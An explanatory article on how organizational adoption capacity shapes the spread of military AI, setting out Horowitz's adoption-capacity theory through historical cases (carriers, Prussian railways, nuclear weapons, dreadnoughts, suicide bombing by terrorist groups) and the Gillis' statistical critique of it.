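# How organizational adoption capacity shapes the spread and risks of military AI

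## What does it mean for a military to adopt AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognizing a vehicle in a photograph, drafting a report, recommending a target or steering a drone. The United States, China, Israel and Ukraine all use it or experiment with it. The US president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related investments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A military can buy AI without adopting it. Adoption means using a technology regularly, with the training, doctrine (the official guidance on how forces fight) and organization needed to use it well.

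### From invention to adoption

A technology goes through several stages before an armed force adopts it, and it can stall at any of them. First it is invented, often outside the military. A defense ministry then purchases it by signing a contract and fields it by issuing the product to units. Use begins when people in those units do real work with it. The force has adopted the technology once it routinely trains newcomers to use it, writes it into doctrine, and reorganizes jobs and units around it.

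In December 2025, for example, the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, which are programs that answer questions and write text. Some three million military and civilian workers have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In September 2026 a senior official said that 1.7 million of them (about 57 percent) had used the portal and that about half a million (17 percent) used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher official figure, which is hard to reconcile with the first unless officials were counting different things.

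Neither count measures adoption. Staff had also used the portal to create 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, yet Harper quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that the department was still looking at how to integrate agents and map the workflows around them. That work is most of what separates use from adoption. Fielding a system is an even earlier step. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps made Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, available to all of its commands in October 2026. The decision gave them access but did not determine who will come to depend on the platform.

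A military can invent a device without changing how it fights. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier towards the end of the First World War, but it was the world's best battleship navy and at first wanted the carrier's planes mainly to spot for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies turned the ship into a mobile airfield. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, treats their change as a model case of military innovation, meaning a significant change in how a military organizes and fights rather than a new device. The American change took field experiments, war games and lobbying by naval aviators, according to The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022).

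### Diffusion and the S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of an innovation over time, across militaries or through the units of one military. The share of possible adopters that have taken up an innovation, plotted against time, often forms a stretched S. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularized this account in 1962. A few early adopters experiment while everyone else waits. The curve steepens as the majority follows, once it can learn from their experience, and then flattens because only the late adopters remain.

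A simple model in which holdouts learn from adopters produces the S-shaped curve. Growth in each period is roughly r × A × (1 − A), where A is the share that has already adopted and r is how readily the innovation passes from adopters to holdouts. A × (1 − A) is 0.0475 at 5 percent adoption and 0.25 at 50 percent, so the innovation spreads about five times as fast in the middle as at the start. At 95 percent, it has slowed to the same pace as at 5 percent.

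The model treats all potential adopters as alike, but armed forces differ. Some cannot pay, and others can pay but cannot reorganize. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, as Horowitz notes, and more time would not have moved it up the adoption curve. Adoption can also stall within a single military. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that unless the Pentagon builds up its policy, workforce and infrastructure, AI adoption will stay confined to a handful of early-adopter offices. They also argue that competition between militaries depends more on how broadly each integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

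The shape of an adoption curve also depends on what is counted. The number of Pentagon staff using generative AI rose from roughly 80,000 in early 2025 to 1.7 million by September 2026, which looks like the steep part of an S-curve. A curve of military units that had changed their procedures would presumably start later and climb more slowly.

### Railways, rifles and the telegraph

Mid-19th-century Europe shows that a military can have access to a technology without having adopted it. Horowitz writes that every country on the continent had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power rapidly. Other armies then reorganized to do the same.

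Much of what Prussia did was administration and training. Its general staff, the permanent body of officers that planned its wars, created a railway section. Prussia sent mobilization orders by telegraph, which cut notification from five days to one. Each train carried a whole battalion, squadron or battery from loading point to destination, so units arrived intact, and soldiers practised loading and unloading boxcars in their normal training. In 1859 one corps completed a practice mobilization in 29 days from Posen, an eastern province with poor communications. These details come from the popular history site Weapons and Warfare. Prussia also borrowed ideas from abroad. Kelley, in *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, credits the American Civil War with setting the standard for railways in military operations, a standard that foreign observers studied.

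The benefit was faster mobilization. In April 1866, on the eve of war with Austria, Moltke, the chief of the general staff, calculated that Prussia could concentrate its army on the border in 25 days, while Austria would need 45 to assemble 200,000 men (*Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*). His reason was that Prussia had five railway lines to the front and Austria had one, so part of the advantage came from track. Prussian infantry also had breech-loaders, which could fire six times as fast as Austria's muzzle-loaders, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Technology and War*. Five lines help only an army that has timetables and troops who know how to board, but the 1866 war doesn't cleanly separate the effects of organization from those of equipment.

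In the war of 1870, the French had railways and a better rifle than the Prussians, the Chassepot, but no equivalent of the Prussian railway section. According to *Populo Summer 2017* (2017), they managed twelve trains a day to the border, while the Germans managed fifty. Differences between the two rail networks may explain some of that gap, but they hardly explain why France had no one in charge of troop movements.

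### What militaries use AI for

Horowitz argues that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a tank. It is a general-purpose technology, which means that it has uses across many fields and that its full benefits come only after complementary changes. A military therefore adopts AI application by application, and can be far along with some while it has barely begun with others.

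Image recognition is among the most established military uses of AI. Developers train an algorithm on labelled pictures to find and tag objects in drone video or satellite images, much as phone software sorts photographs. A senior technical adviser in US Army intelligence said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" because it spared analysts work they had done by hand (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Accuracy depends heavily on conditions. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Those figures predate the current software.

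Militaries use general-purpose language models for staff work, to search, summarize and draft. Pentagon officials have used GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress (Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). An Army pilot program lets soldiers query an AI tool for repair references, record faults for a supervisor to vet, and look up spare parts (Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*). The models are also used for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. How much they do in these areas is less clear. The same Army adviser told Mitchell's audience that AI speeds up research and queries but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist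 today".

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions while a person makes the formal decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such a system: taking in all kinds of data, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common picture, and connecting directly to existing systems so that nobody has to retype anything. An air defender might see which approaching aircraft pose a threat and which units could intercept them, and a logistics planner might see which units will run short of ammunition soonest. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems. Most known uses concern targeting, but *Beyond Targeting* argues that resupply and air sortie planning, which now takes 72 hours, could benefit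 as much.

Autonomy in drones and other vehicles ranges from holding a course when the radio link fails to flying in a coordinated swarm. Much of it involves no decision to fire. Autonomous weapon systems are a narrower category. Once activated, they can select and engage targets without further human action. Military autonomy predates the current wave of AI. In the 1980s the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators turned that mode on, and early Tomahawk missiles navigated by matching the ground below to stored terrain maps. The number of machines involved and the pressure to buy them have grown since then, partly because of the small drones used in the war in Ukraine. By the Brennan Center's count, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026 alone.

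### Why AI usually joins something older

Nearly all of this software is added to a legacy system, meaning equipment, software, data or procedures that were in service before the AI and were not designed for it. Ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, and no armed force can stand down while it rebuilds everything around a new program. Adding software is also cheaper than rebuilding. Horowitz points out that an MQ-9 Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside as the remotely piloted version, since the difference is in the software.

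The other reason is that AI needs data, which has to come from whatever sources the military already has. In the two planning processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, much of the data existed only at individual units, in presentation slides and home-made spreadsheets. Getting access to it was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption* (2026) makes a similar point about the first years of military AI, when fragmented data and legacy systems limited performance before algorithms did.

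Some of these foundations are in poor shape. The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Technology* identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization, including both civilian and security systems. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known cybersecurity weaknesses. One Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2024) that his colleagues were using AI to modernize code whose authors were all long gone. The AI got them 80 to 85 percent of the way, and people completed the rest by hand.

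The Pentagon's AI chief estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). But *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) describes the platform as fusing separate systems and data streams, so it still depends on the older equipment that supplies its data.

### The ordinary checks on a new system

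Armed forces have long had ways to keep bad equipment out of service and limit how they use the rest. Requirements specify in advance what a system must do, how well and under what conditions. In operational testing, its ordinary users try it in realistic conditions. In a legal review, lawyers examine whether forces can use a weapon without violating the law of war. Rules of engagement define when, where and against whom military personnel may use force. Command approval means that an accountable officer decides whether to use the system or carry out a particular strike.

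According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets additional requirements for autonomous weapon systems but does not ban them. Senior officials must review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" before approving it, and the directive also requires testing and training.

Most of these checks were designed for hardware that changes little after it leaves the factory. Older, narrow AI fits that pattern because it does one task and stays fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly, as Kane and Chaudhry observe. US agencies that buy AI have told GAO that they struggle to define requirements, test early and keep evaluating afterwards. Checks that no statute requires are also easier to set aside. A Pentagon board created in January 2026 can waive such requirements for testing, contracting and hiring.

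This raises two questions. The first is what determines how quickly armed forces adopt AI, when many of them can buy similar software. In adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz set out in 2010, the pace depends on how much an innovation costs and how much organizational change it requires. The second is what risks arise when militaries adopt AI in steps, adding each new piece to older equipment, older data and checks written for other purposes.

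## What does adoption-capacity theory say?

Adoption-capacity theory compares what a new way of fighting requires with what each armed force can provide. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adoption fails unless a state has both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it.

Earlier scholars often took this ability for granted. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, suggested in 1979 that states quickly copy one another's military technology. Horowitz points out in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* that research on how economic policies spread generally assumes governments can carry out the policies they want. That assumption works badly for warfare, because military innovations differ widely in what they require and a force can't quickly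 acquire the capacity it lacks. The theory addresses the ability to adopt an innovation, but doesn't explain why a state wants it.

### Major military innovations

The theory applies only to major military innovations. *Book Review*, a critique in the Yale Review of International Studies, quotes the book's definition, under which an innovation must be a major change in the conduct of warfare, matter to leading military organizations, and be intended to turn capabilities into power more efficiently. Capabilities are what a force has, such as ships and trained crews, while power is what it can achieve with them. An innovation doesn't have to involve new equipment. Napoleonic warfare, for example, was an innovation that relied on mass conscription. Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that no use of AI had qualified by 2018.

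Every such innovation has a demonstration point, the moment when a first mover's action makes "the potential of its full capabilities" reasonably well known to everyone else. For nuclear weapons it was the bombing of Hiroshima. For suicide bombing, Horowitz chooses the attacks in Lebanon in the early 1980s, the best known of which hit the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia group responsible, was not the first to use the method, but it ran the first campaign, and the casualties and news coverage made the results widely known.

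The demonstration point is the date from which adoption is timed, because a military can't reasonably be accused of failing to adopt an innovation before it could have known what the innovation was for. Researchers can also use the date to decide when to measure each military's capacity, which is just before the innovation appears. The date is hard to fix for some innovations. Zakheim (1982), in *A Carrier for Admiral Gorshkov*, considers carriers to have proved their dominance at the Battle of Midway in 1942. But the ships and their aircraft kept changing for decades afterwards, so a navy that set out to adopt carrier warfare in 1980 was attempting something different from what it would have attempted in 1945.

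### Financial intensity

Financial intensity is the amount of resources an actor must mobilize to adopt an innovation. It depends mostly on unit cost, meaning the price of one ship, aircraft or bomb, but also on whether the technology has civilian uses. If it does, commercial customers pay for much of its development and support suppliers who will sell to more than one country.

Railways show how much civilian demand can help a military technology spread. The Prussian army gained a great deal from them, but merchants everywhere wanted to ship goods quickly, so companies laid dense networks around the world and no army could keep an advantage in track. Stealth technology has no comparable civilian market, is expensive and complicated, and few countries have copied it. Horowitz expects higher financial intensity to slow an innovation's spread and to make any given state less likely to try to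 adopt it.

### Organizational capital

Organizational capital is harder to measure. Horowitz's book describes it as "a virtual stockpile of change assets" on which a military draws when the character of warfare shifts. It is the nontechnological side of generating force, and it shows in doctrine, education and training. The idea comes from research on companies, where researchers can estimate it by subtracting the value of a firm's physical assets from its stock market value. A company worth $10 billion with $6 billion of plant and equipment would have $4 billion left over, and some of that would be its skill at reorganizing itself. Militaries have no share price, so Horowitz uses three indicators instead.

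One factor is the breadth of a military's critical task, meaning what it believes its central job to be. The concept comes from the political scientist James Q. Wilson's work on bureaucracies. An organization that confuses its goal with its usual way of reaching it finds it hard to switch methods, because a new method looks like abandoning the job. Horowitz's example is the US Army in Vietnam, whose commitment to overwhelming firepower led it into search-and-destroy missions, encouraged it to measure success by body counts, and made counterinsurgency harder to take up. The US Marine Corps defines its objectives more broadly, so under this theory it should be readier to change. Horowitz codes the breadth of the task from internal documents, which takes a good deal of judgment.

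Horowitz also looks at resources for experimentation, using budget data on research and development. A military that spends money on trying unfamiliar methods already has people who know something about them when it needs to adopt them, and it has some practice at changing. A defense ministry can raise this indicator more easily than the other two. In *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz recommended that the United States fund basic research and encourage experiments for this purpose.

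Horowitz's remaining indicator is organizational age, an idea he takes from the economist Mancur Olson. For a state's armed forces, he counts the years since the country last changed its regime or lost a major war. Without such a rupture, an organization accumulates layers of decision-making and people who can block a proposal. Officers whose standing depends on one skill have reason to resist a method that makes the skill less relevant. Defeat or revolution removes many of them. Horowitz therefore treats greater age as a sign of lower organizational capital.

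Europe in 1939 roughly illustrates how the measure works. The German army counts as young because Germany had lost a war in 1918 and changed regime in 1933. France had last suffered a major defeat and a change of regime in 1870–71, so its army was nearly 70 years old by this measure. Within a year the Germans had beaten the French with fast armored warfare, or blitzkrieg. In the CNAS interview, Horowitz names blitzkrieg as the kind of innovation that upsets established powers. One pair of armies proves little, and *Book Review* objects that an old organization may have lasted because it is good at adapting.

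All three indicators have to describe the military as it was before the innovation arrived. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it uses a navy's adoption of carriers as evidence of the capacity that is supposed to explain that adoption.

### The threshold rule

Let M be the money a military can raise and C its organizational capital, and let m and c be the amounts that an innovation requires. Adoption succeeds when

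M > m and C > c.

The two conditions are separate, so a surplus of money can't make up for a shortage of organizational capital. A rich state with too little organizational capital can buy the equipment and still be unable to fight with it. Even if a poor state's army is flexible and knows what to do, the state may never be able to afford the equipment.

The inequalities look more precise than the measurements behind them. Organizational capital has no unit, and Horowitz rates requirements only as high, medium or low. He estimates c from the first mover's organizational capital. This is a reasonable starting point, but it relies on a single organization, which may have had more capacity than the innovation needed.

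Whether a state tries to adopt an innovation depends partly on m and c, since high requirements discourage governments. It also depends on the state's goals, its knowledge of the innovation, its geography, the threats it faces, and its domestic politics. If the state tries, the threshold rule determines whether it succeeds.

Horowitz tests the theory on four innovations with very different demands.

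| Innovation | Money required | Organizational change required | Who adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Major powers first, others as costs fell |
| Battleship fleets | Medium | Medium | Established and rising naval powers |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Mostly young groups |

### Carrier warfare

The Royal Navy started ahead in carriers, with the ships, the money and the first working design. It had also invested more in battleships than any other navy, which helps explain why it first wanted carrier aircraft as spotters. Admirals who had spent their careers in battleships could welcome that role for aircraft because battleships would still do the fighting.

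Using a carrier as a mobile airfield was much harder to accept, because its aircraft would strike the enemy themselves, from well beyond the range of any gun, and the battleship would lose its place at the center of the fleet. Horowitz argues that the United States and Japan saw the possibility sooner because they were rising naval powers with less committed to a fleet built around battleships. American aviators could also argue their case at the Naval War College, where many future US admirals studied or taught. The Royal Navy, by contrast, had set up a naval staff only shortly before the First World War, when civilian ministers insisted on it.

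The critical task explains most of the outcome here. Organizational age explains much less. It is measured from a country's last regime change or defeat in a major war, and the United States had experienced neither since the 18th century, so its navy was old too.

Events outside the navies also mattered. The carrier became an important capital ship only after the Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the size and total tonnage of battleships, according to the US Navy history office's *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine*. But the treaty bound the British, Americans and Japanese alike, so it can't explain the differences among them.

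The American change was also slower than short accounts suggest. The US Navy had seven carriers before Pearl Harbor and had exercised with them extensively, yet its officers still expected a decisive battle between surface fleets, as Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* recounts. Japan's attack in December 1941 sank or damaged eight American battleships but missed the carriers, which left the navy little choice but to rely on them. The British did learn to strike from carriers. In November 1940 their aircraft attacked the Italian fleet in harbor at Taranto, a battle that the introduction to *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (1994) calls epoch-defining. The naval historian Tsukamoto counts Britain with Japan and the United States as the three navies that introduced carriers successfully. The Royal Navy's failure was therefore relative, in that it had carriers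 first but lost the lead in using them.

Even after everyone knew what carriers were for, most navies couldn't operate them well. A carrier crew has to do several difficult things at once: run the ship, launch and recover aircraft from a moving deck, and coordinate with the surrounding submarines and escorts. By 2018, the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgment, was only starting to become competent.

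The Soviet Union is Horowitz's main example of failure. Stalin described a fleet with carriers to his senior officers around 1940. Four decades later, Zakheim reported that the first large Soviet carrier for fixed-wing aircraft might appear near the end of the 1980s. Horowitz attributes the failure to the difficulty of integrating ship, aircraft and fleet.

Inability can't fully explain the forty-year delay, because for part of that time Soviet leaders didn't want carriers. Khrushchev called them "floating coffins", and Admiral Gorshkov, the navy's long-serving commander, mocked them as too expensive and too vulnerable, according to *The Sea Power of the State in the 21st Century*, published by CIMSEC, a US-based naval policy forum. The navy returned to the idea because it needed to operate beyond the reach of land-based aircraft. Only the part of the delay caused by inability is evidence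 for the theory.

After 1945, several countries acquired carrier technology, but the practice of carrier warfare hardly spread. Chavez, reviewing *The Diffusion of Military Power*, quotes Horowitz's conclusion that most countries came to prefer countering carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The size of the gap between acquiring the technology and adopting the practice depends on the standard for success. Horowitz requires something close to a full American carrier group, while a lower standard would include France.

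### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive to develop but comparatively easy to fit into an existing military. Even a crude one gives its owner enormous power, and using it takes far less coordinated skill than operating a carrier group. An air force that already flies bombers doesn't have to rethink its central job to carry a different bomb.

Cost was therefore the main obstacle, and for decades it kept the number of nuclear states small. The early adopters were major powers, and the weapons widened their lead over other countries. Many countries that could have built a bomb instead relied on the United States for protection and accepted the obligations of the alliance.

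Financial intensity can also fall over time. As information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, a nuclear weapons program becomes cheaper, bringing a weapon within reach of states that once had no hope of building one. A government can also spread the spending over many years and still end up with something useful, whereas a half-built aircraft carrier is useless. In terms of the threshold rule, m falls below the M of poorer states, so an expensive innovation that favors rich states at first can later spread to poorer ones.

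### Battleship fleets

The dreadnought, named after the British ship of 1906, was a steel battleship whose main armament was all big guns. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Horowitz rates both its financial and its organizational demands as medium. A large industrial state could afford to build dreadnoughts, and a navy that already operated steel warships had much of the experience it needed.

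Britain introduced the ship and began with a clear lead. But the ship made every existing fleet outdated, which wiped out much of the advantage Britain had built up over earlier decades. Germany had been far behind in older ships and didn't have a large fleet of them to remake or scrap. It was still inferior at first, but then gained on Britain. Horowitz says the battle fleet spread as the theory predicts. He treats the torpedo boats and submarines of the same years as a separate "flotilla" innovation.

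### Suicide bombing

Horowitz applies the same reasoning to suicide bombing by terrorist groups, which also have budgets, hierarchies and members whose reputations depend on particular skills. A commonly cited price for the bomb is $150, so almost any group should be able to afford one. The organizational demands are much heavier. A group has to recruit differently and convince members to accept certain death. It no longer needs to teach attackers how to evade capture or resist interrogation, but it loses each attacker and anything that person knew.

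For a terrorist group, organizational age means the time since its founding. Hezbollah began in 1982 and turned to suicide attacks almost at once, before it had settled habits to unlearn. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA), founded in 1969, was organized into brigades and battalions and listed its volunteers' safety among its criteria for a successful operation. It never adopted suicide attacks. Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction, had long experience with hijackings and assaults and adopted suicide bombing years after its younger rival Hamas.

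Groups also needed someone to learn from. In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but its leader, Osama bin Laden, still sent operatives to study with Hezbollah before the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa, despite the two groups' theological differences. They went for tacit knowledge, which people gain by working with those who already have it. Hamas also seems to have learned from Hezbollah. It apparently began training with the group in Lebanon after Israel deported 415 Palestinians there in 1992, most of them Hamas members.

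In a statistical analysis of 233 groups, Horowitz estimated that a religiously motivated group had a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting suicide bombing in its first five years. The estimate fell to 27 percent by year 15 and to 15 percent by year 22. Among other groups the chance never exceeded 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age made no statistically significant difference. He suggests that religious networks gave groups access to the necessary knowledge and that age then determined whether they could use it. He calls the results on religion suggestive rather than conclusive, because every religious group in the data that adopted the method was Islamic.

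### Who gains and for how long

The theory uses the same two demands to predict how an innovation will affect the balance of power. Costly innovations favor states that are already rich, because few others can afford them. In the CNAS interview, Horowitz says they "help the rich get richer". Cheap innovations are more dangerous to a leading state, because poorer rivals can afford them too.

Heavy organizational demands can also hurt a leading military power because the routines that made it good at the previous kind of war become, in Horowitz's word, an "albatross". Its most senior people often have the most to lose from change, while a smaller or newer force has fewer routines to give up. Horowitz expects cheap but organizationally disruptive innovations to be the greatest threat to established powers.

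Organizational demands also affect how long a first mover stays ahead. If followers only need money, a determined government can raise it fairly quickly, provided it is rich enough. But if they need to retrain a generation of officers and change how people earn promotion, the first mover may keep its lead for decades.

Putting cost and organizational demands together gives four situations:

- If both are high, a wealthy state that manages to adopt will probably hold a long lead. This is the American experience with carriers.
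- If only the cost is high, the rich pull away from the poor, but one rich state can't stay ahead of another for long. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.
- If only the organizational demand is high, nimble newcomers gain, and established powers may take a long time to catch up.
- If both are low, the innovation should reach almost everyone quickly and leave nobody with a lasting advantage.

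None of Horowitz's four cases belongs to the last group, so the book supports that prediction only by extension.

Diffusion also affects the wars themselves. New methods can let states fight farther from home or respond faster to a threat. If an innovation spreads slowly, it may be available to only one side, which tends to make the war short. If it spreads quickly, both sides can use it, and Horowitz expects more intense fighting.

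In 2010 he thought this gave the United States reason to worry. Its strength lay in expensive platforms such as carriers, fighters and bombers, and in the expertise to use them. If an innovation such as unmanned combat aircraft or cyber warfare made those platforms less important, some of that expertise would become a handicap.

### What a state can do if it cannot adopt

A state that falls short of either threshold can still counter the innovation, form alliances or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book.

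Countering means making the innovation less useful to those who have it. Submarines and anti-ship missiles do this to carriers, and a navy can use them without learning to run a flight deck. A state that chooses an alliance can balance, by joining others against the adopter, or bandwagon, by siding with the adopter. Either way, it avoids some or all of the burden of adoption but gives up some freedom of action. An ally may also pass on technology and know-how, as the United States and Britain did with nuclear weapons, so an alliance sometimes leads to adoption later. Neutrality suits a state that can safely stay out of the contest altogether.

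Horowitz expects alliances to become more attractive as unit costs rise and civilian uses become scarcer. *Book Review* reports, for instance, that South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons program once the United States extended its nuclear protection. Terrorist groups have fewer options than states. They can't become neutral, and most are too small to protect one another, so their alliances serve mainly to pass on knowledge.

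Because these alternatives exist, a list of non-adopters includes both states that could not adopt and states that chose a cheaper or safer option. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence of both what each government wanted and what its armed forces could do.

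## How well does the theory hold up against evidence and rival explanations?

Horowitz's cases of carriers, battleships and nuclear weapons each involve only a few states, so other explanations for their adoption are hard to rule out. Suicide bombing is a better test because hundreds of groups could have adopted it. Two critics reran that test in 2014 and reached a different conclusion.

### Age and suicide bombing

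Horowitz narrowed 823 groups in a terrorism database to the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, which removed groups that had existed only on paper or for a single operation. Forty-one of the 233 had used suicide bombing. He estimated how age affected the odds of adoption with logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. In the simplest version, age had a coefficient of −0.066, so each additional year lowered the odds by about 6 percent and ten years roughly halved them. After he allowed for groups' motives, region and links to al-Qaeda, ten years lowered the odds by a little under 40 percent.

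Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) that this result fails to support the theory, partly because Horowitz calculated every group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before. They explain in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) that a group that lasted one year is assigned an age of 1 if it formed in 2005 but 23 if it formed in 1983. Neither group had time to develop the bureaucracy that, according to the theory, makes old organizations rigid.

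The variable therefore records a group's founding date rather than the age it reached. Eighteen of the 41 adopters formed after September 11, 2001. By then suicide bombing was famous, and the American-led war on terrorism may have given new groups reasons to use it. Either factor could produce a correlation between recent founding and adoption, even if flexibility made no difference.

Gilli and Gilli also thought that size was a better measure of rigidity than age. Horowitz had borrowed the term "disruptive innovation" from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who argued that firms struggle to change because of their size, and not necessarily their age. Gilli and Gilli sorted the groups into four bands, from under 100 members to over 10,000. If size makes an organization rigid, larger groups should have adopted less often. Instead, size made no difference in some of their models, and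 larger groups adopted more often in others.

Gilli and Gilli's remaining objection was to Horowitz's assumption about motive. Horowitz reasoned that all terrorist groups should be interested in a promising new tactic because they live under constant threat of destruction. Gilli and Gilli expected interest to be greatest where the enemy was too well protected for ordinary attacks. They measured this protection by the enemy army's mechanization, the number of tanks and other armored vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups fighting more mechanized states were more likely to adopt the tactic. In seven of the nine models that included mechanization, Horowitz's age variable was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

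Horowitz replied in January 2015 that his critics had misunderstood the theory. He wrote that it drew on a wide range of management research and that Christensen's focus on size was irrelevant to it. He argued that founding year was the right measure because what mattered was whether a group already existed when suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s or formed later. He also added models that accounted for each group's last active year and excluded groups that had ended before 1987, when suicide bombing was still rare.

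He also questioned his critics' measures. One size category, 100 to 1,000 members, combines very different groups. The mechanization data stopped in 2001, before the decade in which suicide bombing was most common. And most bombers attack fixed sites such as bases and police stations, or unprotected targets such as Israeli buses, so an army's mechanization may be a poor measure of how hard those targets are to reach.

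In their rejoinder, Gilli and Gilli said that the new models still could not separate the effect of a group's flexibility from that of the period in which it was active. A group active from 1987 to 1997 might have copied the suicide campaigns of Hamas and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers whatever its internal organization, while a group active from 1977 to 1987 had seen few such attacks. They accepted that mechanization was an imperfect measure, but said that 76.7 percent of suicide attacks had struck security or political targets, which are usually well guarded. They had also run the analysis with mechanization levels from 1981, before the first attacks, to rule out the possibility that armies had acquired more vehicles because they feared suicide bombers.

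The critics are right that a measure of age based only on founding year can't show how bureaucratic a short-lived group became. Their finding that age missed the 5 percent significance level in seven of nine models is weaker evidence than it sounds. The data are compatible with age having no effect, but they don't show that it has none, and with only 41 adopters it is hard to separate the effects of several causes. A better test would follow each group year by year for as long as it existed, recording its actual age, its size, the attacks it could have learned from and the strength of its enemy.

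National armed forces rarely disband, so the problem of disbanded groups hardly affects Horowitz's other cases. Gilli and Gilli call his book a cornerstone of the field and agree that organizational obstacles can slow the spread of an innovation. But if suicide bombing doesn't support the theory, the main evidence for it comes from a few navies and nuclear powers.

### Unwilling or unable?

The argument about motive applies to any study that only counts adopters. The share of armed forces that adopt an innovation is the share that want it, multiplied by the share of those that can manage it. If a fifth adopt it, that could mean that all of them wanted it and a fifth managed it, or that only a fifth wanted it and all of those managed it. Horowitz assumes equal interest and so treats every non-adopter as incapable, which favors his theory.

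The PIRA shows how hard it is to tell whether a group can't adopt a method or doesn't want to. According to Horowitz, it forced drivers to deliver car bombs by threatening their families, but it didn't ask its own members to carry out suicide bombings. He attributes this to the group's age, its military-style structure and its concern for volunteers' safety. Yet an organization that values its members' lives may not want to use suicide bombing. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca, whose work Horowitz discusses, suggest that the PIRA feared losing the local support that hid it from the authorities. The Colombian guerrilla group FARC is better evidence of a limit on capacity because it reportedly tried to adopt suicide bombing and failed.

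Groups also stop using methods they have mastered. Hezbollah had not carried out a suicide attack for years when al-Qaeda's operatives came to learn from it in the 1990s, although it evidently still knew how. A group's age only increases, so it can't explain why the group takes up a method, drops it and later returns to it. Gilli and Gilli conclude from case studies of Hezbollah, the Tamil Tigers, Chechen rebels and the PIRA that changes in the balance of forces on the ground can explain these shifts.

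Another problem is that inferring capacity from success is circular. Horowitz tried to avoid this by measuring capacity before an innovation appears. A group's founding date meets that standard, but some of his explanations of particular groups do not. He left groups' critical tasks out of the regressions because he had no data on them. Yet he suggests that the Tamil Tigers adopted because they may have had an especially broad outlook, and that Fatah held back because its expertise in hijacking and assault may have given it a narrow one. Because these explanations rely on a factor he didn't measure, similar ones could be made to fit almost any outcome.

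Measuring interest and capacity separately would avoid both problems. Budget requests, trial units and internal debates show whether a military wanted the innovation. The time it took to change its doctrine, training and promotion rules for an earlier, unrelated innovation indicates how easily it can reorganize. People who don't know the outcome should do the scoring, using a definition of adoption they set in advance. The most useful cases would be militaries that wanted an innovation, spent heavily on it and still failed. The Soviet carrier program qualifies only for the years when Soviet leaders wanted carriers.

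### Threats and military culture

Under a demand-based explanation, armed forces change when an enemy makes their existing methods fail. The mechanization result is the best statistical evidence for this among terrorist groups. But need can't be the whole explanation, because terrorist groups are generally far weaker than the states they fight, yet 192 of the 233 never used suicide bombing. Suicide bombing also wasn't always a last resort. Hezbollah ran its campaigns when it was relatively strong, and the Tamil Tigers used suicide attacks alongside many other tactics.

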